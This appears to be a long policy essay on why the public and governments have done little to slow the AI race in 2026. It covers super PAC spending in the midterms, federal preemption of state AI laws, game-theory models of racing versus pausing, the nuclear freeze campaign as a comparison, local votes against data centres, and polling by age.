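Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal rules for AI, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing. Super PACs are funds that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry pioneered this model in 2024, when it raised a huge sum, punished candidates who favoured rules it opposed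 and rewarded allies in both parties.

A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, so people in the AI industry paid for both sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
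| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future spent far less than the $200 million Common Dreams had expected. Its high success rate is poor evidence of influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. A week before the election, Sledge analyzed official filings and found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

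Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. His loss was Leading the Future's best-known victory, but Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Spending by opponents of regulation therefore cannot fully explain his loss, and voters may have preferred his opponent for reasons unrelated to AI.

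The victory also damaged the fund. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a fund closely linked to Leading the Future then put $4.8 million into the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The Republican it supported, Darline Graham, lost.

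*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI funds together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. That result probably reflects crypto more than AI, since the main crypto fund alone spent $166 million.

Some of the winners also disagreed with the fund that had helped them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the fund's donors opposed.

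### Why a few companies can outweigh a worried majority

A legislator has to weigh how many votes each side can take from her, and most worried voters will not change their vote over AI. Suppose her district has 300,000 voters and 64% of them, the national share, think AI is moving too fast. If 1% of those worried voters would vote against her for ignoring the issue, she risks losing 1,920 votes. If a fund representing a handful of companies could turn 2% of all voters against her with a hostile advertising campaign, she risks losing 6,000. To lose fewer votes, she should therefore side with the fund, although nearly two thirds of her constituents disagree with it.

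Worried voters become a bigger electoral threat than pro-AI spending once slightly more than 3% of them would switch their votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks they already are. He told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

A fund can put pressure on legislators without campaigning in every district. Every legislator in the country could see $8 million go into one Manhattan primary and wonder whether she would be next. The companies also employ people to read bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. An individual voter gains almost nothing from studying even one of them, so she will not notice when a committee weakens a clause.

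Blocking a law is also much easier than passing one. A federal bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats in January 2027, so they will need four Republican senators to pass an AI law. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters of the 60-vote rule after the election.

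Legislators can obstruct one another without any outside lobbying. The House Democrats' leader had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee heads lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from states such as California. Many technology companies want a federal law to override those rules, which lawyers call *preemption*. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that by November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block states from enforcing such laws. Roll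 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another attempt in June 2026, a draft that a safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year freeze in a budget bill | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws and cutting some broadband funds | No statute behind it |
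| June 2026 | Three-year freeze in a House draft | Not law |
| July 2026 | FTC statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, which would stop states adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | One sponsor is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a state can back down before a court rules, as Colorado did. After Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced the act with a weaker law that mainly requires companies to notify people.

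In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the senate. Voters do not seem to have minded Fiefia's position. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary four months later, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

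The obstacles in Congress stopped the industry as well as its critics. Even with a friendly Republican majority, the companies could not get the override they wanted. But a stalemate hurts the critics more, because developers can keep training larger models unless a new law stops them.

### The case policymakers make for themselves

An official can also oppose strict rules because he thinks they would do more harm than good. He may expect AI to make the country richer. The technology trade group estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The group chose the assumptions behind this estimate, but even a tenth of that amount would matter to a government.

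He may also doubt that anyone knows which rules would work. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group, complains that some state laws require websites to check users' ages while others limit the personal information they may collect to do so. People outside the industry have doubts too. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Mills that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not an existential risk. Even under the proposal to let stricter state laws survive, someone would have to decide which of two different laws is stricter.

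Officials most often say that restraint would help China. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, promised that even his safety bill would keep the United States in the lead, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most Americans also want the country to stay ahead.

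The government has not always acted as if its fear of losing ground to China came first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments. An administration unwilling to lose any ground to China would be unlikely to approve such sales, so officials may sometimes use the rivalry as a convenient reason to refuse rules they dislike anyway.

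### A model in which rational states race to disaster

Suppose that the fear is sincere, and that both governments know AGI might destroy them. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two identical states that can each deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability q the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs are

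Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

A state prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. The term (1 − q)D is in both lines, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

(1 − 2S)qV > I.

The cost of a catastrophe does not affect a state's choice between leading and following, because the state bears that cost either way. Suppose AGI costs the leader $1 trillion to deploy and is 80% likely to be safe. If it is safe, the leader gets $4 trillion and the follower gets nothing. If it causes a catastrophe, each state loses $20 trillion. The leader can then expect to lose $1.8 trillion and the follower $4 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. If the catastrophe cost each state $200 trillion instead, the expected losses would rise to $37.8 trillion for the leader and $40 trillion for the follower,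 and leading would still be better by $2.2 trillion.

Tan calls this the "suicide region", where AGI is valuable enough to be worth winning but not enough to justify the danger. In the example, it covers every V between $1.25 trillion and $6.25 trillion.

Fear can even speed up the race. If each state believes that its own AGI is safer than its rival's, leading has the extra benefit

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety),

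which grows with the size of the catastrophe. With D at $20 trillion and a ten-point difference in safety, it adds $2 trillion to the reasons for going first. Tan therefore predicted that a limited disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Trump's refusal to slow down after the Hugging Face attack fits this prediction, but it would also fit a president who simply did not believe the warnings.

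Governments could change the payoffs by making the leader pay damages. If the follower gets no share of the prize, Tan's equations imply that eliminating the suicide region would require a penalty as large as a whole state's loss from the catastrophe, which no company could pay. Sharing the prize works better in the model because two states that each receive half have no reason to hurry.

### A model in which self-interest leads to a pause

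Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. Their model also has two states, but each chooses between racing and pausing, and a state that pauses keeps working slowly and with complete safety. The safety level s is 1 for a pausing state and 0.85 for a racing state, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins.

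A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. With s′ for the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Take two evenly matched states with W = 1. In the paper's example with little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 5), the payoffs to one state are:

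| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| This state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A state should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. If each trusted the other to pause, both would pause.

Other values of C give different answers. Write P for a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, R for its chance when it alone races, and T for its chance when it alone pauses. With s fixed at 0.85, pausing is better against a rival that pauses if

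C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − P/R) − 1,

and against a rival that races if

C > sW/(1 − s) × (P/T − 1) − 1.

In the example, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 9. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 9 each should pause whatever the other does.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when one state holds back. In Tan's model, its rival deploys an equally dangerous AGI, so holding back makes nobody safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning with a safe system, and two states that both pause avoid the danger completely. If a pausing state could never beat a racing rival (T = 0), its gain from racing against that rival would be P × s × W, and C would cancel out, as D does in Tan's model.

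Neither assumption describes the real race very well. A state that stopped training large models would probably not reach superintelligence first, and no amount of care would make the risk zero. Tan also leaves out the choice campaigners care about most, both states stopping together. He doubts that voluntary pauses would last, because they do not remove the advantage of going first.

Whether a ruler races also depends heavily on how bad he thinks losing would be. When W = 1, a ruler who thinks coming second is as bad as extinction has a C of zero and will race. Most citizens would presumably rather live in the second most powerful country than die, so their C is higher than his.

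A lead does not solve the problem either. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it should pause once C is above about 1, even if its rival races. But the rival would keep racing until C reached 3.7, because racing is its best chance of catching up. An American government that expected this from China could reasonably refuse to stop first.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. As evidence, they cite expert statements, the 2023 summit in Britain, new government safety institutes and Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked more than a year before their paper appeared. They concede that a country is not a single rational player, and that a party trying to keep the presidency may choose policies that hurt the country in the long run. A president who would be blamed for falling behind China next year might race even if pausing would be better for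 Americans.

### How waiting could make restraint harder

Governments could wait and restrain AI later if the danger becomes clearer. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether they would still be able to by then. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who predicted in 2023 that governments would regulate AI. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, moves large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and lets each country check that the others comply.

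As hospitals, armies and offices come to depend on AI, restricting it will look more disruptive. Investors will have funded data centres on the assumption that the models keep improving, and people may have grown attached to AI companions or credit AI with a new medicine. AI companies will also be richer and better able to lobby. Peter Barnett thinks the benefits of restricting AI would still outweigh the disruption, but the disruption would be immediate and voters would notice it.

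Dependence on AI would be much less of an obstacle to an agreement that stopped only new training, because people could keep using the systems they already had. A hospital that relies on a current model, for example, would not need a newer one. People can also depend on AI and still dislike it. In November 2026, two thirds of American voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, although many of them presumably used it. Peter Barnett himself expects job losses and misuse to turn some people against it.

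He rates dependence as difficult to reverse, but company influence as reversible. Some technical changes would be almost impossible to undo. Training a frontier model may take 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer of a dangerous model can copy it, and there is no known way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, by a factor of somewhere between three and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips much more easily than they can find every room with 1,200.

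Peter Barnett admits that nobody can say when it will be too late, because researchers cannot yet measure how close a model is to being dangerous. He recommends acting early, starting with cheaper steps such as fitting new chips with devices that report their location and making companies disclose what their models can do. A government that waits until the danger is practically certain might find that the chips and models have spread too widely to control. But an official who doubts the danger can use the same lack of measurements to argue that a ban is not yet justified.

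## Evidence that separates the explanations

Most of the explanations predict that many people will worry and few will act, which is what has happened. Choosing between them requires evidence on questions where their predictions differ.

| Explanation | Do people approve of the gamble when asked? | Do the informed act more? | Do people with different stakes differ? | Does the same public act against other dangers? |
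|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits justify the risk | Yes | No | Yes, the old and ill accept more risk | Yes, if the danger brings no prize |
| People look only a few years ahead | They hardly care either way | Only if they learn that the danger is close | Yes, people who value later generations object more | Only if the danger seems close |
| People care too little about others | No | No | Yes, people act where they gain personally | Only for a personal gain |
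| People feel powerless | No | Only if they also learn that they can win | Yes, people with more influence act more | Yes, if they expect to win |
| People don't believe the warnings | They see no gamble | Yes | Only if their beliefs differ | Yes, if they believe in the danger |
| Fear, distraction or a lack of organisers | No | Not much | Yes, people act when the danger touches their own lives | Yes, if the danger is vivid and someone organises |
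| Governments are slow | No | Yes | No | Yes, but laws come late |

These predictions are rough, and several explanations can be true at once. Slow government cannot explain the lack of protest, so the evidence below mainly concerns the other six.

### What people approve of, and what the informed do

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, so they do not approve of the current gamble on it. But the pollsters did not tell respondents what they would gain by going ahead or how likely disaster was.

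A choice experiment could test whether the promised benefits of AI explain the public's inaction. Researchers would show each person several pairs of policies, randomly varying the chance of extinction, the years of healthy life that success would add, and the length of any delay. They could then estimate each person's break-even risk, the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits, and check whether people with a higher break-even risk are less likely to act. If those who would refuse the gamble are just as inactive, the promised benefits do not explain the inaction.

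On the second question, information makes people somewhat more worried, but neither the headline experiments nor the Harvard event showed that anyone then acted. Even in the AI companies, where people know most, the great majority did not sign the July letter. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, tried to explain a similar case, in which many people expected a nuclear war and knew how terrible it would be, yet did nothing to prevent one. They blamed a sense that individual action made no difference, and predicted that teaching people about the danger would achieve little unless it also made them feel capable of doing something.

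That prediction suggests an experiment with four groups. One would hear the case that AI is dangerous, another evidence that campaigns can win, a third both, and the last neither. Six months later the researchers would count letters to Congress, donations and attendance at meetings. If disbelief is the main obstacle, the first group should act more. If powerlessness is the main obstacle, only people who heard that campaigns can win should act more. Because few people do any of these things, the study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who act.

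### The nuclear freeze

On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. It was the largest political rally in American history up to then, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The campaign had begun in December 1979, when Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. She told them that most Americans would support this if the Soviet Union had to stop too.

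Activists then put the freeze to local votes. It won in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts in November 1980, and at 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont in March 1982. That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on it, together covering about a third of the American electorate. The freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72% supported it and 20% opposed it.

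Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that nuclear war might also cause human extinction. The people who marched against it were not unusually far-sighted or generous compared with Americans now. Some are the same people, since anyone who was 20 at the New York rally was 64 in 2026. One marcher among a million had no more influence over Soviet and American missiles than a protester outside OpenAI has over its next model. If selfishness explained why the public has not campaigned against the AI race, it should also have kept people at home in 1982.

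The million people who protested were about 0.4% of the population, so most Americans stayed at home. The years before the freeze campaign were much quieter. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980, while the superpowers went on building them. People's basic values cannot have changed much between 1979 and 1982. If the same values went with both silence and mass protest, something else must determine which of the two a country gets.

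This comparison is slightly weaker evidence against short time horizons than against selfishness. In 1982 a war could have begun at any time, so even people who cared only about the near future had reason to fear it. But many Americans also expect superhuman AI within a few years, so short time horizons do little to explain their calm about it.

Several things other than values differed between the two cases:

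| | Nuclear arms race, 1982 | AI race, 2026 | Explanation that the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Bombs had already destroyed two cities | Nobody has built a superintelligence | Disbelief |
| The demand | Both superpowers stop where they are | Conditional pauses, a treaty, safety laws, a say for workers | Lack of organisation |
| Who could agree to it | Two governments | Several companies and at least two governments | Powerlessness |
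| Existing organisations | Churches, unions, peace groups | Mostly new groups | Lack of organisation |
| Personal benefit on offer | None, apart from protection against the enemy | Cures, wealth, perhaps a much longer life | The benefits justify the risk |

The demand for a nuclear freeze may itself have mattered a great deal. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) says the freeze was "simple and clear", unlike most questions of nuclear policy. Organisations that already had members then spread the demand. Nearly all the large American religious bodies except the fundamentalist ones endorsed it, along with 25 national unions and hundreds of other groups, many of which had never taken a position on defence. By contrast, PauseAI, which has built groups in more than 15 countries, reports that it has had about $600,000 to work with since 2023.

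The last row does not rule out the utility explanation. AI might bring benefits that missiles could not, such as a cure for ageing, so people who marched against missiles might still accept a risk from AI. But supporting the nuclear freeze also meant giving something up, since many people believed that new weapons deterred the Soviet Union. President Reagan said that a freeze would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail, and polls suggested that its supporters would not have accepted one that locked in a Soviet advantage. Americans who want slower AI development but also want to stay ahead of China face a similar conflict, which did not prevent a movement in 1982.

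Opposition from the White House did not prevent a strong public reaction either. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the nuclear freeze campaign, and he sent officials around the country to speak against it. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement.

The two campaigns are also at different stages. The attack on Hugging Face happened only five months before the end of 2026. Five months after Forsberg's proposal appeared in April 1980, the freeze campaign had not yet won a vote, and the New York rally was still 21 months away.

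### What the freeze achieved

The nuclear freeze campaign did not achieve its goal. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had put the freeze in its platform. Evidently, not all of the 72% who supported the freeze based their vote on it, just as most voters in 2026 did not base theirs on AI. Journalists lost interest and the movement dwindled.

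The freeze movement did have some effect before then. In December 1982 Congress held up money for producing the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement and say that no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme before. Reagan also changed his language. From April 1982 he said repeatedly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

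Wittner thinks the movement pushed Reagan towards the arms agreements of the late 1980s. He thinks it also influenced the Soviet leader who signed them, Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met the movement's leaders. But Reagan himself feared nuclear war, and he expected his arms build-up to force the Soviets to negotiate. At a Wilson Center event, a historian and a retired arms negotiator agreed with most but not all of Wittner's argument. The Foreign Policy Association adds that Reagan weakened the movement by adopting disarmament as his own cause, and that people then lost sight of the original aim of stopping weapons production.

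In the forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie, a researcher who has joined AI protests, estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze by 20–40 percentage points and the chance of the later treaties by 5–15 points. He spent only a few hours on each historical case, so these figures are guesses. A commenter objected that none of the movements he studied had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Charlie replied that nuclear power and genetically modified crops had also been worth a great deal to companies, and that Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control on national security grounds.

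One historical case cannot show which of the differences mattered, because they all changed together, but a field experiment could vary them separately. The freeze began with resolutions in a few dozen small towns. Campaigners could copy that by choosing 60 towns at random from a longer list and proposing a resolution in each for a joint American and Chinese halt. They would work through churches and unions in half of the towns and only advertise in the other half. If turnout at meetings rose only where churches and unions took part, the explanation would be a lack of organisation. If turnout stayed low everywhere, disbelief or the attraction of the benefits would look more likely.

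### The votes against data centres

The local votes on data centres in November 2026 provide a second comparison, with the same public and almost the same industry. Mills reports 41 contests. In 27, voters approved restrictions or expressed opposition, and in 13 they rejected proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters turned down an extra review for large projects. Other trackers include up to 47 contests, with similar results.

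Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the ballot measures on data centres, and that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed development. It cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to one. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Political spending that can frighten a legislator seems to have been much less effective when residents voted on the question themselves.

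These people could have been reacting to the AI race, or to a large building near their homes that uses a lot of water. The text of the measures suggests it was the building. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common kind limited electrical power, typically to 25 megawatts. Others dealt with size, farmland, tax incentives or residents' right to be consulted, and some only imposed a pause of a few months. One Kansas measure, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. None of these limits depends on what the computers are for, so the usual cap would allow a 20-megawatt building that tests dangerous models but prohibit a 100-megawatt one that stores personal photos.

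Residents gave similar reasons in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026): electricity bills they can barely afford, noise, pollution, water and officials who keep projects secret. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she was not against AI but objected that the data centre industry had ignored local communities.

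The best evidence for this reading comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares people who use AI heavily with people who never do. In the summer of 2026, 54% of non-users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups differed far less over data centres, with 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposing one in their area. If views of AI drove that opposition, heavy users should have been much more willing to live near a data centre.

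Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres also reflects unease about AI itself. In the CBS News exit poll, views of AI and of local data centres were correlated, although party may account for part of that, since Democrats tend to dislike both. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. The pollster Brent Buchanan heard people in focus groups call them "soulless" and wonder whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democrats, thought that voters were angry at a world that was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". The power caps are consistent with either reading, because 25 megawatts is roughly the dividing line between ordinary data centres and the huge sites that AI companies want.

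Most of the opposition is probably about local costs, along with a general distrust of technology companies. Very little of what voters said concerned extinction, so the votes do not show that Americans have begun to resist the race. They do show that people have time for politics about technology, and that promised benefits do not always win their consent. CBS News had found earlier in the year that more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, and Ohio's Chamber of Commerce was promising billions of dollars of investment.

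But the campaigns don't show whether selfishness, powerlessness or a lack of organisers better explains the muted reaction to the AI race. Residents had bills to protect, neighbours to organise them and a vote that would decide the matter, and the AI race offers none of these. The bans have also had little effect on the industry. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Campaigners say they blocked or delayed 75 projects in early 2026, but their figure may include projects that fell through without a ban.

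A survey experiment would show how much AI itself contributes to opposition. Researchers would describe a building of the same size, using the same amount of water and power, to everyone, but tell a third of people that it would train AI models, a third that it would stream films and a third that it would make batteries. They would also promise half of each group that their bills would not rise. If the promise removed most of the opposition, people were mainly worried about bills. If people who received the promise still objected more to the AI building than to the battery factory, AI was part of the reason.

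### The young and the old

The utility explanation predicts that older people will accept more risk from AI, because they have less time to wait for a safer version. One poll fits this prediction, but three found the opposite. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 70% of adults under 30 said that AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over, according to Pointer's report in The Epoch Times. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 64% of adults under 30 said "too fast", compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over. A later YouGov poll and one by Fox News also found that older people were more likely to think AI was moving too fast.

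| Poll | Answer | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September, in Pointer | AI is moving too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| YouGov, early May | AI is moving too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| YouGov, late May | The pace is about right | 28% (under 45) | 18% (45 and over) |
| Annenberg, summer | AI will harm the country | 47% (under 30) | 30% (65 and over) |
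| Annenberg, summer | Government has regulated AI too little | 74% (under 30) | 70% (65 and over) |
| Annenberg, spring | AI will help medical research | 43% (under 30) | 63% (65 and over) |

Young people may have changed their minds over the summer. Gallup (2026) reports that opinion of AI worsened during the year, particularly among young adults. The polls also used different wording and age groups, so no single poll supports a strong conclusion.

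Bostrom's formula shows that even a reliable age gap would be a weak test. If safety research cuts the danger by a tenth each year, a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk has fallen to 13%, and a 60-year-old with 23 years left until it has fallen to 29%. Both should say that AI is moving too fast if they think the risk today is 50%, and neither should if they think it is 5%. If they agree on the risk, their answers should differ only when it is between 13% and 29%, so a pollster would first have to ask them what they think it is.

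Polling on AI and medicine is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on self-interest. People over 65 and those aged 50 to 64 are the most hopeful about what AI will do for medicine, and people over 65 have the least time left to benefit. If self-interest decided their views, they should be the most eager for AI to advance quickly, yet in several polls they were the most likely to want it to slow down. However, hoping for progress in medical research is not the same as expecting a cure for ageing, and some of them may be thinking of their grandchildren.

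Fear for jobs could also produce the pattern in the AP-NORC poll. In YouGov's May survey, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of this age group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, while people over 65 were a little less likely to expect it. This evidence is also mixed, because a May survey by CBS News (2026) found the young somewhat less pessimistic about jobs than the old.

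Worry about one's own job does not match the age pattern in views of AI very well. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 29% of those under 30 and 8% of those over 65, most of whom had retired. If that worry determined people's views of AI, the middle group should have been the most negative. But the youngest group was more negative, with 53% expecting AI to harm the country, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49. Younger people may fear for careers they have not started, like some of the students and young union members Mills writes about.

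In the September AP-NORC poll, party made a bigger difference than age, with a gap of 22 points between Democrats and Republicans. The party gap was nine points and then five in YouGov's two spring polls. Trump publicly rejected a slowdown between the spring and September polls. Different pollsters asked these questions, but the change is what one would expect if many people take their opinion of AI from politicians they trust. It is harder to explain by how long people have to live or how much they would gain from a cure, because neither depends on which party they belong to.

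### Illness, children and faith

Age is a poor proxy for what people stand to gain or lose from AI because so much else changes with it. Comparing people of the same age would be more revealing. If utility explains people's views, a seriously ill person of 50 should want AI sooner than a healthy person of 50, a difference the job market would not explain. If concern for later generations matters, a parent of 35 should object more than a childless person of 35. Annenberg's tables divide people only by party, age and use of AI, so they cannot be used to test either prediction.

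Campaigners sometimes appeal to future generations. After residents of Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres, Governing quoted an organiser saying the ban would protect "current and future generations". Residents had also complained about noise, dirty air and electricity rates, so we cannot tell from her words which concern motivated them to vote.

Religion could either strengthen or weaken opposition to the AI race. Someone who expects an afterlife may have less use for a thousand extra years on Earth, and so less reason to gamble on AI, but she may also be less afraid of the world ending. Most churches supported the nuclear freeze campaign, but the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against it and told an interviewer that the saved would not have to live through the final catastrophe. Falwell was also a conservative who supported Reagan, so his theology may not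 have been why he opposed the freeze.

The best study would follow the same people for several years, as Annenberg did over four months when it re-interviewed 93% of its panel. Each year some of them would retire, fall seriously ill or have a first child. The researchers would ask everyone how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how fast they wanted AI to develop and what they had done about it. If people wanted AI to develop faster after a diagnosis, but their estimate of the danger stayed the same, that would be evidence for the utility explanation. If retirement made people calmer, their fear had been about work. If new parents became more worried but no more active, that would suggest that the public's inaction does not come from a lack of concern for the future.
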